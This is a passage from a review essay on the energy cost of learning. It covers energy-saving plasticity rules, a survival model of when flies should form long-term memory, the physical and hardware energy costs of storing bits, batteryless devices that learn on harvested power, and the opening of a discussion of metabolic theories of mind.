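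Van Rossum and Pache point to signs of such limits in animals. During motor learning, plasticity occurs only on certain branches of a neuron, and experimenters cannot induce late LTP twice in rapid succession. Competition could also arise naturally if a neuron's synapses draw on a limited supply of material. But Van Rossum and Pache's simulations assume that the network uses no energy to calculate changes it doesn't make. A real neuron would need some signalling to select the synapses with the largest changes, and that signalling might use some of the energy saved.

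### Learning only from mistakes

Backpropagation also changes weights when the network already gives the right answer, because these changes make the answer more definite. Pache and van Rossum (2026), in *Mistake gating leads to energy and memory efficient continual learning*, remove many of these changes. Their approach builds on the one in their earlier paper *Lazy learning* (2023), which also uses M1 to measure energy.

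The simplest version changes the weights only after a mistake, as a perceptron does. It learned the training images quickly but did not easily reach the highest accuracy on new ones. It stops learning once it classifies every training image correctly, even if some are barely on the right side of the boundary between two digits. A slightly different image may then fall on the wrong side.

The improved version keeps a record of every image the network has got wrong, and changes the weights whenever one of them comes up again, even if the network now gets it right. This corrected the weakness and reduced the number of changes by 50–80% in most tests. M1 also fell, although the average change was larger.

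When Pache and van Rossum trained the network on a larger collection of 240,000 digits, it needed only 12% of the usual number of changes. When they blurred the images to make learning slower, it still needed only about 20%, because it was already classifying about 90% of the blurred images correctly by the end of the first pass.

The method saved nothing when a network learned to classify colour photographs of animals and objects from scratch. The network got almost every image wrong at first, so it added nearly all of them to the record. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a network on seven categories and then added three more. With the early layers fixed, learning from mistakes roughly halved the number of changes needed. This suggests the method is better suited to an animal that already knows a good deal about its surroundings than to one learning everything for the first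 time.

A brain that uses this rule would also need to keep fewer experiences for later replay. With the digits, the number of images in the record grew roughly as the square root of the number available, so quadrupling the available images about doubled the number stored. Pache and van Rossum compare the record to the hippocampus, which may hold recent events until the cortex has learned from them.

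Mistakes produce a characteristic electrical signal in the brain, the error-related negativity. If people learn by the proposed rule, something they once got wrong but now get right should still produce an error-like signal when they meet it again. Recording brain activity during a memory task could test this, although finding the signal would not show that it serves to save energy.

### When saving on learning uses more energy elsewhere

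A network that learns only from its mistakes usually needs more images to reach the same accuracy. M0 and M1 don't include the energy used to process those images. In a brain, this is the energy of signalling, which may be larger than the energy of changing synapses. If changing synapses takes a tenth as much energy as fast excitatory signalling, near the top of Karbowski's usual range, a rule that removes 80% of the changes saves energy equal to 8% of signalling. Processing 8% more images would cancel that saving, if signalling energy rises in proportion to the number of images.

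The fly experiments suggest that learning uses more energy than Karbowski estimated. If so, a few extra examples would matter less. But the experiments don't show how much of that extra energy goes into changing synapses, so we can't conclude from them which kind of energy a learning rule should save.

Other research looks for learning rules that make the trained network use less energy. *Energy Efficient Sparse Connectivity from Imbalanced Synaptic Plasticity Rules* aims for a rule that leaves fewer active synapses. Since most of the brain's energy goes to signalling, such a rule can reduce energy use for as long as the network operates, even if learning itself takes more energy.

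*Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* describes a simulated network of spiking neurons that learned ten categories of image from three examples each. The network then went through a phase resembling deep sleep, in which slow waves of activity reactivated what it had learned and its synapses kept changing. Afterwards it classified images more accurately and its neurons fired less, so its estimated power use fell. Power use fell further when the connections between layers could change as well as those within one layer. The estimate includes energy for maintaining synapses, firing and transmission, but has no separate entry for changing synapses, so it can't be used to work out how long the network would have to run to save more energy than it used in sleep.

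Some models that seem to concern learning also measure energy use by firing. In *Metaboplasticity* (2025), simulated neurons with a poor energy supply barely strengthened their synapses over 30 seconds, while those with a plentiful supply strengthened them considerably. But the simulation measures energy use by firing rate. Neurons that fire more tend to change their synapses more under many learning rules, so we can learn little from the result about how much energy the changes themselves take.

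### A limit on power

M0 and M1 measure the total energy used in learning, however long it takes. In an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), Ungureanu and van Rossum propose that power, the energy available per second, limits learning because the brain cannot store energy. They suggest this limit might explain why a synapse that has just changed cannot change again for a while, and why synapses compete to change.

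The premise is too strong if taken literally, since glia store some fat and glycogen. But neurons keep only a small stock of ATP, so a limit on how fast they can replace it is plausible. Such a limit would matter for caching, which reduces total energy use but makes all of a neuron's synapses consolidate at the same moment, requiring a burst of power. If power is limited, it might be better to consolidate smaller amounts more often, or a few synapses at a time, even if this used more energy in total.

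Flies' mushroom body neurons use extra fuel for up to eight hours after spaced training, so they do spread the work out. That may have nothing to do with a power limit, since making and moving proteins takes time anyway.

In a related kind of model, learning draws on a reserve that runs down and refills. *F3-AGI v4.0* (2026), a proposal for machine learning, includes a rule in which each change to the weights reduces a reserve by the size of the change, and a low reserve makes later changes smaller. This is closer to a hungry animal's situation than a fixed limit on power, because how much the network can learn depends on how much it has recently learned. The rule doesn't address when an animal should choose to learn, which is a separate problem from how to learn with less energy.

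### What the models assume about energy

Van Rossum and Pache acknowledge that nobody knows which process uses most of the energy in lasting plasticity. It might be protein synthesis, moving proteins to synapses, rebuilding a synapse's internal skeleton or growing new synapses. They can compare learning rules without knowing how many joules plasticity uses, but that figure is needed to judge whether any of the savings matter to an animal.

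Estimates of the energy a fly needs to change one synapse vary widely. Girard and colleagues calculated about 9 picojoules from the molecular processes involved. The 100 million changes needed to learn to read digits would then take about 1 millijoule, a small fraction of the 600 millijoules a fly uses in a day. But if the estimated 100 millijoules for one fly memory went entirely into changing 1,000 synapses, the same training would take 10 kilojoules, which a fly would use in about 46 years. A fly would hardly benefit from a more efficient learning rule at the lower estimate, but could not learn such a task without one at the higher estimate.

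The models also assume that each synapse uses energy independently of its neighbours, but synaptic tagging and capture suggests that one round of protein synthesis can serve many synapses. If neighbouring changes share most of their energy, the energy used depends on how many neurons make new protein, not how many synapses change. Confining changes to 60 or 100 neurons would then save a great deal of energy, much more than choosing the largest changes across a whole layer. In a network with 1,000 hidden neurons, 1% of the synapses from the inputs is about 7,800, or eight per neuron on average, so most neurons might still have to make new protein.

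Other experiments suggest that neighbouring synapses compete for material. Strengthening two close together could then take more energy than strengthening two far apart, which would favour spreading changes out. Timing might also matter, since strengthening a synapse twice in quick succession could use more or less energy than doing so on two separate occasions. Van Rossum and Pache leave out these interactions because, as they acknowledge, it is not even known whether the interactions raise or lower the energy used.

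Their measures also leave out any energy that learning uses regardless of how many synapses change, such as the energy for replaying recent experience. If this fixed amount is large, a rule that halves the number of changes but doubles the number of learning sessions could use more energy overall. Girard and colleagues propose comparing animals that learn one association with animals that learn several, which would help show how large that amount is.

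## A model of when learning is worth its energy

Even with a learning rule that saves energy, an animal may or may not benefit from storing a particular lesson. Jiang, Foyard and van Rossum (2024), in *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it*, treat this as an economic decision, like whether to pay for an education, which usually pays off if the person lives long enough afterwards and doesn't go bankrupt first. Their simulated flies can store a lesson as ARM, which takes no energy but fades, or as LTM, which lasts but uses up part of the energy reserve. Jiang and colleagues look for the policy that gives the flies the longest average life, whereas most models of learning from reward and punishment maximize reward.

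### Two ways to die

The simulation runs in one-day steps, and each fly has a daily hazard *h*, the probability that it dies that day. If *h* stays constant, a fly lives 1/*h* − 1 days on average.

One part of the hazard is starvation. The fly's energy reserve, *M*, runs from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and a full reserve holds about 1 joule. The daily starvation hazard is

*h* = exp(−3.9*M*)

Jiang and colleagues chose 3.9 so that a fly with a full reserve lives about 50 days, which is typical of well-fed laboratory flies. A fly with an empty reserve has a hazard of 1 and dies that day.

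The other part comes from an odour that the fly meets every day. A fly that approaches the odour dies with a probability called the stimulus hazard, while avoiding it carries no risk. Laboratory shocks do not kill flies, but in nature a shock might mean that a predator is near. Untrained flies approach half the time. A fly must escape both dangers to survive the day, so its total hazard is 1 minus the product of its chances of surviving each one.

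### The same lesson for a full fly and a half-full one

Suppose storing one lesson as LTM takes 0.1 of a full reserve. Because the hazard curve is exponential, this multiplies the starvation hazard by exp(0.39), or about 1.48, whatever the reserve was before. A half-full fly starts with seven times the hazard of a full one, so the same lesson raises its hazard by seven times as much in absolute terms.

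To see whether the lesson is worth its energy, suppose also that the stimulus hazard is 0.1, that the lesson makes the fly avoid the odour completely, and that the reserve doesn't change in any other way. An untrained fly approaches the odour half the time, so the lesson removes a daily risk of 0.05.

| | Full reserve | Half-full reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Starvation hazard before the lesson | 0.020 | 0.142 |
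| Starvation hazard after the lesson | 0.030 | 0.210 |
| Increase | 0.010 | 0.068 |
| Total hazard without learning | 0.069 | 0.185 |
| Total hazard after learning | 0.030 | 0.210 |
| Average life without learning | 13.4 days | 4.4 days |
| Average life after learning | 32.4 days | 3.8 days |

A lesson is worth storing when it removes more daily risk than it adds. The full fly therefore more than doubles its expected life by learning, while the half-full fly shortens its life. The half-full fly would also gain from learning if the odour were more dangerous, with a stimulus hazard above about 0.16.

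This example compares LTM with learning nothing. But the flies can also use ARM, which removes some of the danger without using any energy, so LTM is worth its energy only if it removes more of the danger than ARM does.

### How the simulated flies learn

The model follows the mushroom body circuit, with one set of synapses for approach and another for avoidance. The choice between approaching and avoiding an odour is partly random, but the fly avoids the odour more reliably when the avoidance synapses are stronger relative to the approach synapses.

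When a fly approaches the odour, it receives a punishment equal in size to the stimulus hazard. The synapses that drive approach then weaken in proportion to the difference between the punishment the fly received and the punishment it expected. The expected punishment starts at zero and grows with each encounter, so repeated encounters weaken the synapses less and less. On days when the fly avoids the odour, the expected punishment drifts back towards zero.

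Changes stored as LTM do not decay, but those stored as ARM shrink each day to 34% of their size the day before. Jiang and colleagues took this rate from a 1994 experiment by Tully and colleagues, in which 92.5% of flies avoided an odour after massed training but only 52.5% did so four days later.

Jiang and colleagues modeled the energy used by LTM in two ways, called M1 and M0. Under M1, a fly uses 0.27 of a full reserve for each unit of synaptic change. Under M0, it uses 0.1 each time LTM changes a synapse. Both figures are based on Mery and Kawecki's survival test. Jiang and colleagues report that forming LTM in that test cut the survival of female flies from 26 hours to 22. If those flies died of thirst, the figures are too high, and LTM would be worth forming at lower reserves.

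### ARM alone or LTM alone

Jiang and colleagues first simulated 10,000 flies that could use only one kind of memory throughout their lives. With a stimulus hazard of 0.2 and a half-full reserve, flies that used ARM lived 5.6 days on average. Flies that used LTM lived 4.4 days under the M1 cost and 2.4 days under the M0 cost.

The flies with ARM never avoided the odour more than about 70% of the time, because they forgot much of each lesson before the next. Those with LTM avoided it almost perfectly after about four days, but they used energy to form the memories. Under M1, only the first few lessons took much energy, because later changes were small. Under M0, every correction took as much energy as the first, and five would empty a half-full reserve.

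The ranking is more reliable than the exact lifetimes. According to the published equations, a fly that keeps a half-full reserve and approaches the odour on 30% of days should live about 4.2 days, not 5.6.

With a stimulus hazard of 0.1, ARM beat learning nothing at every starting reserve the researchers tested. This follows from the assumption that ARM takes no energy, although Pavlowsky and colleagues found that flies' neurons do use extra ATP after massed training. LTM beat ARM only under the M1 cost and with a large starting reserve. LTM became the better choice at a smaller reserve when the odour was more dangerous.

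In the simulation under M0, flies that always used LTM died sooner than flies that learned nothing, even if they started with a full reserve. The full fly in the example above gains almost 20 days because it needs only one lesson and uses 0.1 once. In the simulation a fly needs several lessons, and under M0 it uses the full amount of energy for each. Whether a lasting memory is worth forming can therefore depend on whether a synapse uses energy in proportion to how much it changes, which no experiment has settled.

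### Why a hungry fly should care less about the future

Models of reinforcement learning usually include a discount factor, a number chosen by the modeller that makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. A hazard model doesn't need a chosen discount factor, because a danger next week matters only if the fly is still alive then.

Suppose a fly has a constant daily hazard of death of 0.1 and faces an additional risk of 0.05 on a single day. If the additional risk comes today, it shortens the fly's average life by 0.45 days. If it comes in ten days, the loss is 0.16 days, because the fly has only a 35% chance of living that long. With a constant hazard of 0.2, the same risk shortens average life by 0.20 days if it comes today and by 0.02 days if it comes in ten days. The fly with the higher hazard discounts the future more steeply.

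The model also estimates the chance that a hungry fly dies before ARM fades. If starvation is the only risk, a full fly has a 92% chance of surviving four days and a half-full fly has a 54% chance. The half-full fly therefore loses more by forming the memory and is less likely to be alive to use it.

In an appendix to their April 2024 preprint, Jiang and colleagues work out roughly when ARM is the better choice. ARM tends to be better when the fly's expected life is short, the danger is mild, ARM fades slowly or LTM takes a lot of energy. The same is true when a lesson hardly changes what the fly will do, which is usually the case late in learning. But a fly could hardly calculate its life expectancy from such a formula, so the researchers looked for a simple rule that uses only what a fly might be able to sense.

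### Switching between ARM and LTM

The simplest such rule is to use LTM when the reserve is above a threshold and ARM otherwise. Jiang and colleagues tested it on simulated flies whose starting reserves ranged evenly from empty to full. Under the M1 cost, flies with the best threshold outlived those that always used ARM and those that always used LTM. Under M0, the rule helped only when the odour was very dangerous.

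A threshold on energy alone has the drawback that a well-fed fly uses LTM even for tiny corrections to what it already knows. The researchers therefore added surprise to the rule. If Δ*R* is the size of the surprise, a fly uses LTM when

*c*M × *M* + *c*R × Δ*R* > 1

Under the M1 cost, the flies lived longest when *c*M was about 1.01 and *c*R about 1.76. Under M0, the best values were 0.97 and 2.35. On its first encounter with the odour, a fly expects nothing, so the surprise equals the stimulus hazard. The rule then gives the reserve a fly needs before it should form LTM.

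| Surprise | Reserve needed under M1 | Reserve needed under M0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | More than a full reserve |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Jiang and colleagues write that a fly needs more energy to switch to LTM under M0 than under M1. By their own values, this is true only for surprises below about 0.06. For larger surprises, a fly should form LTM at a lower energy reserve under M0 than under M1. This makes sense because M0 uses a fixed amount of energy, which is less per unit of change when the change is large.

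The best settings hardly depended on how dangerous the stimulus was, so simulated flies that used one pair of settings for every hazard level lived almost as long as flies with settings tuned to each. The combined rule also did better than ARM or LTM alone when the odour was only sometimes dangerous, and when the flies gained or lost a fixed amount of energy each day. Flies with a large daily loss were going to die soon anyway, and LTM made them die sooner. Flies with a daily gain benefited from forming LTM, since they were unlikely to starve later. This fits the finding that real flies starved for a day still form LTM after spaced training if they can eat afterwards.

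How the rule combines energy reserve and surprise matters less than that it uses both. In the published version, a rule that required both a high reserve and a large surprise did as well as one that added the two, and so did a rule that required at least one of them. The preprint had reported that both alternatives did worse.

There is some evidence that surprise has a similar effect in real brains. Neuroscientists usually interpret dopamine as a signal of the difference between expected and actual reward, and in mammals dopamine makes late LTP easier to produce. The rule also resembles the mistake gating of Pache and van Rossum, in which a network changes its synapses only for examples it gets wrong. But the simulated fly still stores an unsurprising lesson as ARM, whereas a network with mistake gating may store nothing.

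### Where the model and the flies disagree

Jiang and colleagues adapted the simulation to food by making each approach to an odour add half of a full energy reserve, up to the maximum, with starvation as the only danger. When the flies met the odour every day, a short-lived memory that takes no energy was best, because each meal refreshed it. When they met it every second day, long-term memory was better. In both cases, learning helped only if the flies used energy at a moderate rate. Flies that used very little were in no danger of starving, and flies that used a lot starved even with the food.

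LTM for food helped the simulated flies most when their reserves were high, whereas real flies form it only when hungry. Jiang and colleagues suggest that LTM may use some other scarce resource or do some other harm. A simpler possibility is that food is worth little to a full fly. The simulated energy switch leaves this out because it only controls where a lesson is stored.

The rule also conflicts with how flies learn to avoid shocks. A simulated fly with a full reserve stores its first lesson as LTM, because that lesson is the most surprising, and becomes more likely to use ARM as the lessons become familiar. Well-fed real flies do nearly the opposite, forming LTM after five spaced lessons but not after one. Jiang and colleagues deliberately left out the effect of spacing and suggest adding it. Doing so might change the surprise term considerably, because repetition would have to make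 LTM more likely.

### What the model assumes about hunger and fitness

Nobody has measured how a fly's risk of dying depends on its energy reserve, so Jiang and colleagues had to assume the curve, though they think the experiment would be straightforward. The 50-day lifespan sets the risk for a fly with a full reserve, and the rest of the curve is a guess. If flies died only when the reserve reached zero, using a tenth of a half-full reserve would add nothing to that day's risk, and the sevenfold difference in the example would disappear. Forming LTM would still shorten the life of a fly that was steadily running out of energy, because its reserve would reach zero sooner.

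The main simulations also leave out ordinary energy use. A simulated fly draws on its reserve only for LTM, as if it ate just enough each day to cover everything else. A real fly uses about 0.6 joules a day, more than half of a full reserve, so a fly with a half-full reserve and no food would run out within a day. The simulated flies with half-full reserves therefore represent poorly fed flies rather than starving ones. A starving fly has even less reason to form LTM, so this simplification doesn't undermine the explanation of why starving flies stop forming it.

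Average lifespan is also an imperfect measure of evolutionary success, which depends on offspring. Jiang and colleagues point out that a population might do better if its members' lifespans varied widely, so that some survived a famine. A more immediate problem is that a model based only on lifespan leaves out any effect of learning on reproduction. Mery and Kawecki's High-learning flies survived just as well when they had to keep learning, but laid fewer eggs.

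### A reserve that is only a number

In other models, the energy supply affects learning, but learning does not affect the energy supply. *Metaboplasticity* describes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons in which temperature stands in for the energy supply. At 20°C, the low-energy condition, the neurons fire less than at 34°C, and each pairing of pulses changes a synapse less. After 30 seconds, the average synaptic strength was 0.202 at 20°C and 0.215 at 34°C, on a scale from 0 to 1. The warmer network also began to fire in synchronised bursts, which the researchers regard as a loss of useful information, so stronger synapses did not mean better learning.

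Changing a synapse in that network doesn't deplete any store of energy, so not learning saves nothing. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, however, learning leaves the fly with less energy later, so it makes sense to ask whether a memory is worth storing.

That reserve is a number in a computer program, which lowers it by a set amount after each change to LTM. When the number falls, the calculated chance of death rises, but the computer is no closer to running out of power. Jiang and colleagues have published the code, so anyone can run the policy without using flies. Metabolic theories of mind address whether a reserve of this kind could matter in the way a living body's does.

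Jiang and colleagues suggest that their findings might also apply to artificial systems with limited battery life, where the model's energy variable would track a real store of energy. In the doctoral thesis *Energy Dependent Reinforcement Learning based on the Neuronal Mechanisms*, Jiang (2024) added energy-dependent rules to standard algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it has to discover. The simulated agents lived longer and gave up little of the reward they could have earned by always choosing the best option.

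## Whether learning is energetically free for a machine

A computer can simulate a starving fly without running short of power itself, but this does not show that machines learn without using energy. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) write in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* that ordinary processors have no energy expenses "analogous to neural tissue", because they carry out the same operations whether a connection is strong, weak or zero. The energy a network uses on such a processor therefore does not depend on the strength of its connections, but changing a connection can still take energy.

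### The physical minimum

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that erasing one bit can take. A memory cell with unknown contents may be in either of two states, but after erasure it is in one known state. The cell has become more orderly, so by the second law of thermodynamics its surroundings must become at least as much more disordered. The cell therefore gives off heat of at least

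*kT* ln 2 ≈ 1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K × 300 K × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ J

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature, here roughly that of a warm room.

Overwriting a weight erases its old value, which requires a minimum amount of energy. For a 32-bit weight, the minimum is about 9 × 10⁻²⁰ J, close to what a cell gets from two ATP molecules. A computer could avoid using this energy by keeping every old value, since the limit applies only to erasing, but its memory would eventually fill up.

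### What real memory uses

Girard and colleagues compared their estimate for the fly with computer hardware. A typical solid-state drive writes up to 3 gigabytes a second and draws about 10 watts, which comes to about 0.5 nanojoules (nJ) per bit. Caches, the small, fast memories on a processor chip, use only picojoules per bit.

Other kinds of memory use more. In *Design-Time Optimization of Deep Neural Networks for Intermittent Learning on Microcontrollers*, Schubert, Kasper and colleagues (2026) measured the energy used to save data to a ferroelectric memory chip, which keeps its contents without power. They connected the chip to a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, and saved between 10 and 300 kilobytes at a time. Their formula for the energy of a save was wrong by 0.15 millijoules on average, or 0.9%, so an average save took about 17 millijoules. If the sizes were spread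 evenly over the range, this is about 14 nanojoules per bit, including the energy the microcontroller used during the transfer.

| | Energy per bit (J) |
|---|---|
| Physical minimum for erasing a bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Cache on a processor chip | about 10⁻¹² |
| Solid-state drive | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Ferroelectric chip with microcontroller | about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Long-term memory in a fly, estimated | 10⁻² |

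Even a cache uses hundreds of millions of times the physical minimum energy. Writing a bit takes the same energy whatever its value, so van Rossum and Pache regard the number of changes (M0) as a reasonable measure of energy use in digital memory. They also note that storing two 32-bit numbers in a computer's main memory takes far more energy than multiplying them. Engineers therefore also have reason to look for learning rules that change fewer weights.

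### Comparing a lesson with a lesson

Girard and colleagues conclude that computers store information with six to seven orders of magnitude less energy than flies, and add that computers are designed to process data in large blocks. A solid-state drive can't write ten bits by themselves, as a fly may in effect do. If the drive has to write a 4-kilobyte block to store them, the ten bits take about 16 microjoules (µJ), or 1.6 µJ each. This shrinks the gap between fly and drive from about 20 million times to about 6,000.

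The two figures also cover different work. The estimate for the fly, if it measures energy use at all, includes everything the fly does to form the memory, while the figure for the drive covers only storing a result that a processor has already computed. It is fairer to compare the fly with a small machine that learns from one example.

*On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026) reports a training run of 200 passes through 90 images, which took about nine minutes and 0.07 watt-hours, or 250 J. That is about 14 mJ for each of the 18,000 image presentations. The fly uses an estimated 100 mJ over five lessons, or 20 mJ per lesson. The two learners have little else in common, and the match is probably a coincidence. But the similar figures suggest that much of the large gap comes from comparing all the work of learning with a single act of storage.

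The microcontroller drew 0.50–0.59 watts while calculating and 0.33–0.40 watts when idle, so about two-thirds of the energy went to keeping it switched on. Similarly, an animal uses energy to maintain its brain whether or not it learns.

### Four meanings of cost

Learning can thus take a machine about as much energy as it takes a fly. But when people say that learning is costly for an animal, they may mean any of four things:

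1. Learning turns usable energy into heat.
2. Someone pays for the energy.
3. The energy comes out of a reserve that the learner must refill to keep running.
4. The state of that reserve determines whether the learner learns.

A fly uses energy to form memories, draws that energy from a limited reserve, and stops forming some memories when food is short. A desktop computer that trains a network also uses energy, which it gives off as heat, and its owner pays for the electricity. But the computer has no reserve to run down, because power arrives as fast as it is used. After a day of training, it can run just as well the next day, and an ordinary training program doesn't check the energy supply before changing a weight. The owner may stop the training to save money, but that decision depends on the owner's budget, not on how much energy the computer has left.

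Battery-powered devices resemble the fly more closely, because training drains the battery and the device stops when the battery is empty. *Hypnos* (2026) describes a system for small devices that typically have only a few milliwatts of power. The device learns lightly from new data during daily use, and consolidation happens on its smart charger once someone puts the device there. This resembles synaptic caching and, more loosely, the way a meal after training lets hungry flies form LTM. *Hypnos* reports 22 times less computing for learning than a method that replays compressed earlier data.

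### Devices that learn on harvested energy

Some small devices have no battery and collect all their energy from their surroundings. They store it in a capacitor, which holds much less than a battery but charges quickly. The survey *Energy-Aware Deep Learning on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (2025) explains that such a device switches on when the capacitor reaches a set voltage and runs until the voltage falls to a lower one.

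Earlier devices of this kind could only apply what a larger computer had learned for them. *Intermittent Learning* (Lee, Islam and colleagues, 2019) describes three that also learn. One used solar power to learn what air quality was normal, so that it could report anything unusual. Another learned to detect people from changes in a radio signal that also powered it. The third learned to tell gentle from abrupt arm movements and got its power from them.

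The solar device works as follows:

1. The solar panel charges the capacitor. Once this holds enough energy for at least one action, a signal wakes the microcontroller.
2. A program called the planner chooses an action, such as reading the sensors, learning from an example or classifying one. It looks a few actions ahead and picks the sequence that comes closest to a target, such as a certain number of examples to learn. The programmer sets the target.
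3. The microcontroller carries out the action in pieces, each small enough to finish on the energy available. Learning takes 9.3 mJ, in three pieces.
4. If the power fails during a piece, the device loses that piece's partial results and starts it again when power returns. The results of finished pieces are in memory that needs no power.
5. If there is some light but not enough for a full cycle of learning, the device collects examples, saves those likely to improve its accuracy and learns from them later.
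6. At night the device is essentially off. The next morning it resumes learning.

The energy in the capacitor therefore affects whether the device learns, much as food supply affects learning in a fly. When energy is short, the device keeps the example and postpones learning from it, whereas a starving fly still stores the lesson, but as ARM.

### How the device saves energy

The device that recognised arm movements used 5.4 mJ to learn from an example and 0.06 mJ to classify one. Reading the sensor and summarising the data took another 5.9 mJ in either case, so learning from a new reading took about twice as much energy in total as classifying it.

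Lee and colleagues saved energy mainly by learning less often. Their devices either compared each new example with earlier ones and discarded those unlikely to add much, or picked examples at random. The devices learned from 44% of the examples and reached an average accuracy of 80%, compared with 78–86% for three conventional programs that used every example. Devices that spent 90% of their time on learning and did not select examples needed twice as many learning steps to reach about the same accuracy.

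Van Rossum and Pache's simulations ignored the energy needed to decide which changes are worth making. In a comparable case, Lee and colleagues found that choosing an example to learn from took between 1.8 µJ and 270 µJ, depending on the method, which is at most 5% of the energy for learning from it. Choosing examples is simpler than choosing synapses, so we can't infer how much energy a neuron would use, but the measurements show that a selective learner can save more energy than the selection takes.

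Lee and colleagues moved the radio-powered device from 3 metres to 5 and then 7 metres from the transmitter. The voltage it harvested fell from 3.1 to 0.9 volts, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 46%. The device had less energy for learning the signal patterns at each new distance, but weaker signals are also harder to learn from, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

### How far such a device resembles a hungry fly

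Lee and colleagues designed their system for tasks in which energy and data tend to arrive together, or in which data are always available. The arm-movement device is an example of the first, since the shaking supplies both the data and the power. Plaçais and Preat made the same point about starving flies that remember a meal, since the meal provides both the energy and the thing to remember.

The solar device, however, does nothing to obtain energy. A hungry fly searches for food and may die if it chooses badly, but the sun shines on the panel whatever the planner chooses. Running out of energy also does the device little harm, because it keeps what it has learned and starts again when there is light. Using too much energy on learning delays the device but may kill a fly. That difference will matter for metabolic theories of mind.

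### Later work on learning with little power

Much of the later research tries to fit larger networks into the same small energy supply. Schubert and colleagues split the training of a network between its layers. When the stored energy falls below a threshold, the microcontroller saves its progress to ferroelectric memory and resumes after recharging.

With this arrangement, each layer has to finish on one charge, so a network can be too demanding even if it uses little energy in total. A network that uses more may still work if it spreads the use evenly. This resembles the power limit that Ungureanu and van Rossum proposed for brains. Schubert and colleagues' error figures imply that the backward pass through a layer, which calculates how to change the weights, took about six times as much energy as the forward pass. They measured this on a test bench and did not run the network on harvested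 power.

Mishra, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting DNN Training for Intermittently-Powered Energy-Harvesting Micro-Computers*, made the training itself depend on energy. In each training step, their method leaves out a proportion *d* of the network's neurons:

*d* = *d*max × (1 − *E*/*E*max)

Here *E* is the energy available and *E*max the most the device ever has. If the method can leave out at most half the neurons and the device has a quarter of its maximum energy, it leaves out 37.5% of them. It also stores numbers less precisely when energy is low. But the values of *E* came from recordings that the researchers fed into the training program. The network learned to cope with shortages it would meet later, while the computer that trained it need not have been short of energy.

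Other systems try to prevent learning from using up energy that the device needs for its main job. *E-QUARTIC* (2024) warns that training on a device can strain its energy store and make ordinary classifications less reliable. Its system plans training around the energy it expects to harvest. In *Managing Task Execution for Unknown Workloads in Batteryless IoT* (2026), a controller chooses between running a task and sleeping to build up charge. Its inputs include the capacitor's voltage and size and the time since the last power failure. It learns when to run tasks by training with capacitors of many sizes, so it does not need a fixed voltage threshold.

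A device can also avoid the problem by letting another machine do the learning. The survey *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026) advises against some forms of reinforcement learning on batteryless devices because training takes too much time and energy. *Reactive and Proactive Migration for Edge AI Training* tests devices that send their partly trained network or their data elsewhere when their energy falls below a threshold. An animal that is too short of energy to store a lesson, such as a hungry fly, can't have another animal finish storing it.

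### Robots that collect their own fuel

A few robots do act to obtain energy. The Bristol Robotics Laboratory built one, EcoBot-III, around 2010. It used microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria digest food and release electrons, and it moved to collect its own food and water and got rid of the waste. Its engineers were testing whether a robot could keep itself powered, not how it should divide its energy between moving and learning.

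A robot that combined this with Lee and colleagues' planner would face a problem closer to the fly's. It would have to use some of its energy reserve to learn where food was, and learning too much could leave it without enough to reach the food.

### Energy as a number in a program

A program can imitate all of this without any limit on its real energy. In *F3-AGI v4.0*, the reserve that shrinks with each weight change is a variable called virtual ATP. It also falls when the program's artificial neurons are active, and it recovers at a fixed rate without the program doing anything. It has a minimum above zero, and a shortage makes the weight changes smaller but cannot stop them.

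Henrique Oliveira, who wrote the paper for the company Polybee AI Research, acknowledges that virtual ATP is a proxy for computing work and not a measurement of power. His tests also give little reason to think that the variable helps. The program learned five small artificial tasks in sequence, and Oliveira compared it with three other methods:

| Method | Final accuracy | Total size of weight changes (M1) | Running time |
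|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44% | 3,434 | 0.92 s |
| Training that protects important old weights | 91% | 7,987 | 2.32 s |
| Learning only from mistakes | 51% | 3,040 | 0.29 s |
| *F3-AGI v4.0* | 92% | 2,737 | 1.06 s |

The paper's headline saving of 65.7% in M1 is relative to the method that protects old weights, and the saving relative to ordinary training is about 20%. *F3-AGI v4.0* combines virtual ATP with learning from mistakes and its own way of protecting old weights. Oliveira did not test a version without virtual ATP, so the other two parts may account for the whole improvement.

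The running times show how far virtual energy can differ from real energy. The program skipped 93% of its weight updates but still took slightly longer than ordinary training. Running time on one computer is a rough guide to electricity use, so the program may well have used more real energy than ordinary training, even though it used less virtual energy.

The paper's other claims also need caution. The program solved 38% of 50 visual puzzles that Oliveira had used during development, but only 11% of 350 that he had not inspected. It scored highest on interactive games that he had built himself.

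Lee and colleagues' planner also relies on a number, its measurement of the energy in the capacitor, but a wrong number has a different effect there. If virtual ATP were reset to its maximum after every step, the program would make larger weight changes and the computer would run as before. If the solar device's sensor always showed a full capacitor, the device would attempt learning steps it could not finish. The power would fail, and the device would lose the unfinished piece and start it again when power returned.

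## What the cost of learning means for metabolic theories of mind

Running out of energy only delays the solar-powered device that Lee and colleagues built, but it may kill a fly. This difference matters greatly in metabolic theories of mind, which tie having a mind or experience to being a living body. But supporters of these theories did not base them on memory experiments, so the fly results support them only if something connects the energy used in learning to the theories' claims about mind and experience.

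### What the theories claim

Hans Jonas set out the classic metabolic theory of mind in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A living thing constantly replaces the material it consists of, so it exists only as long as it keeps taking in matter and rebuilding itself, whereas a stone goes on existing if nothing happens to it. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, quotes Jonas's remark that "the organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". Because a living thing can fail to keep going, food is good and danger is bad for the living thing itself. Jonas thought that a machine steered by feedback can pursue a target but has no needs of its own.

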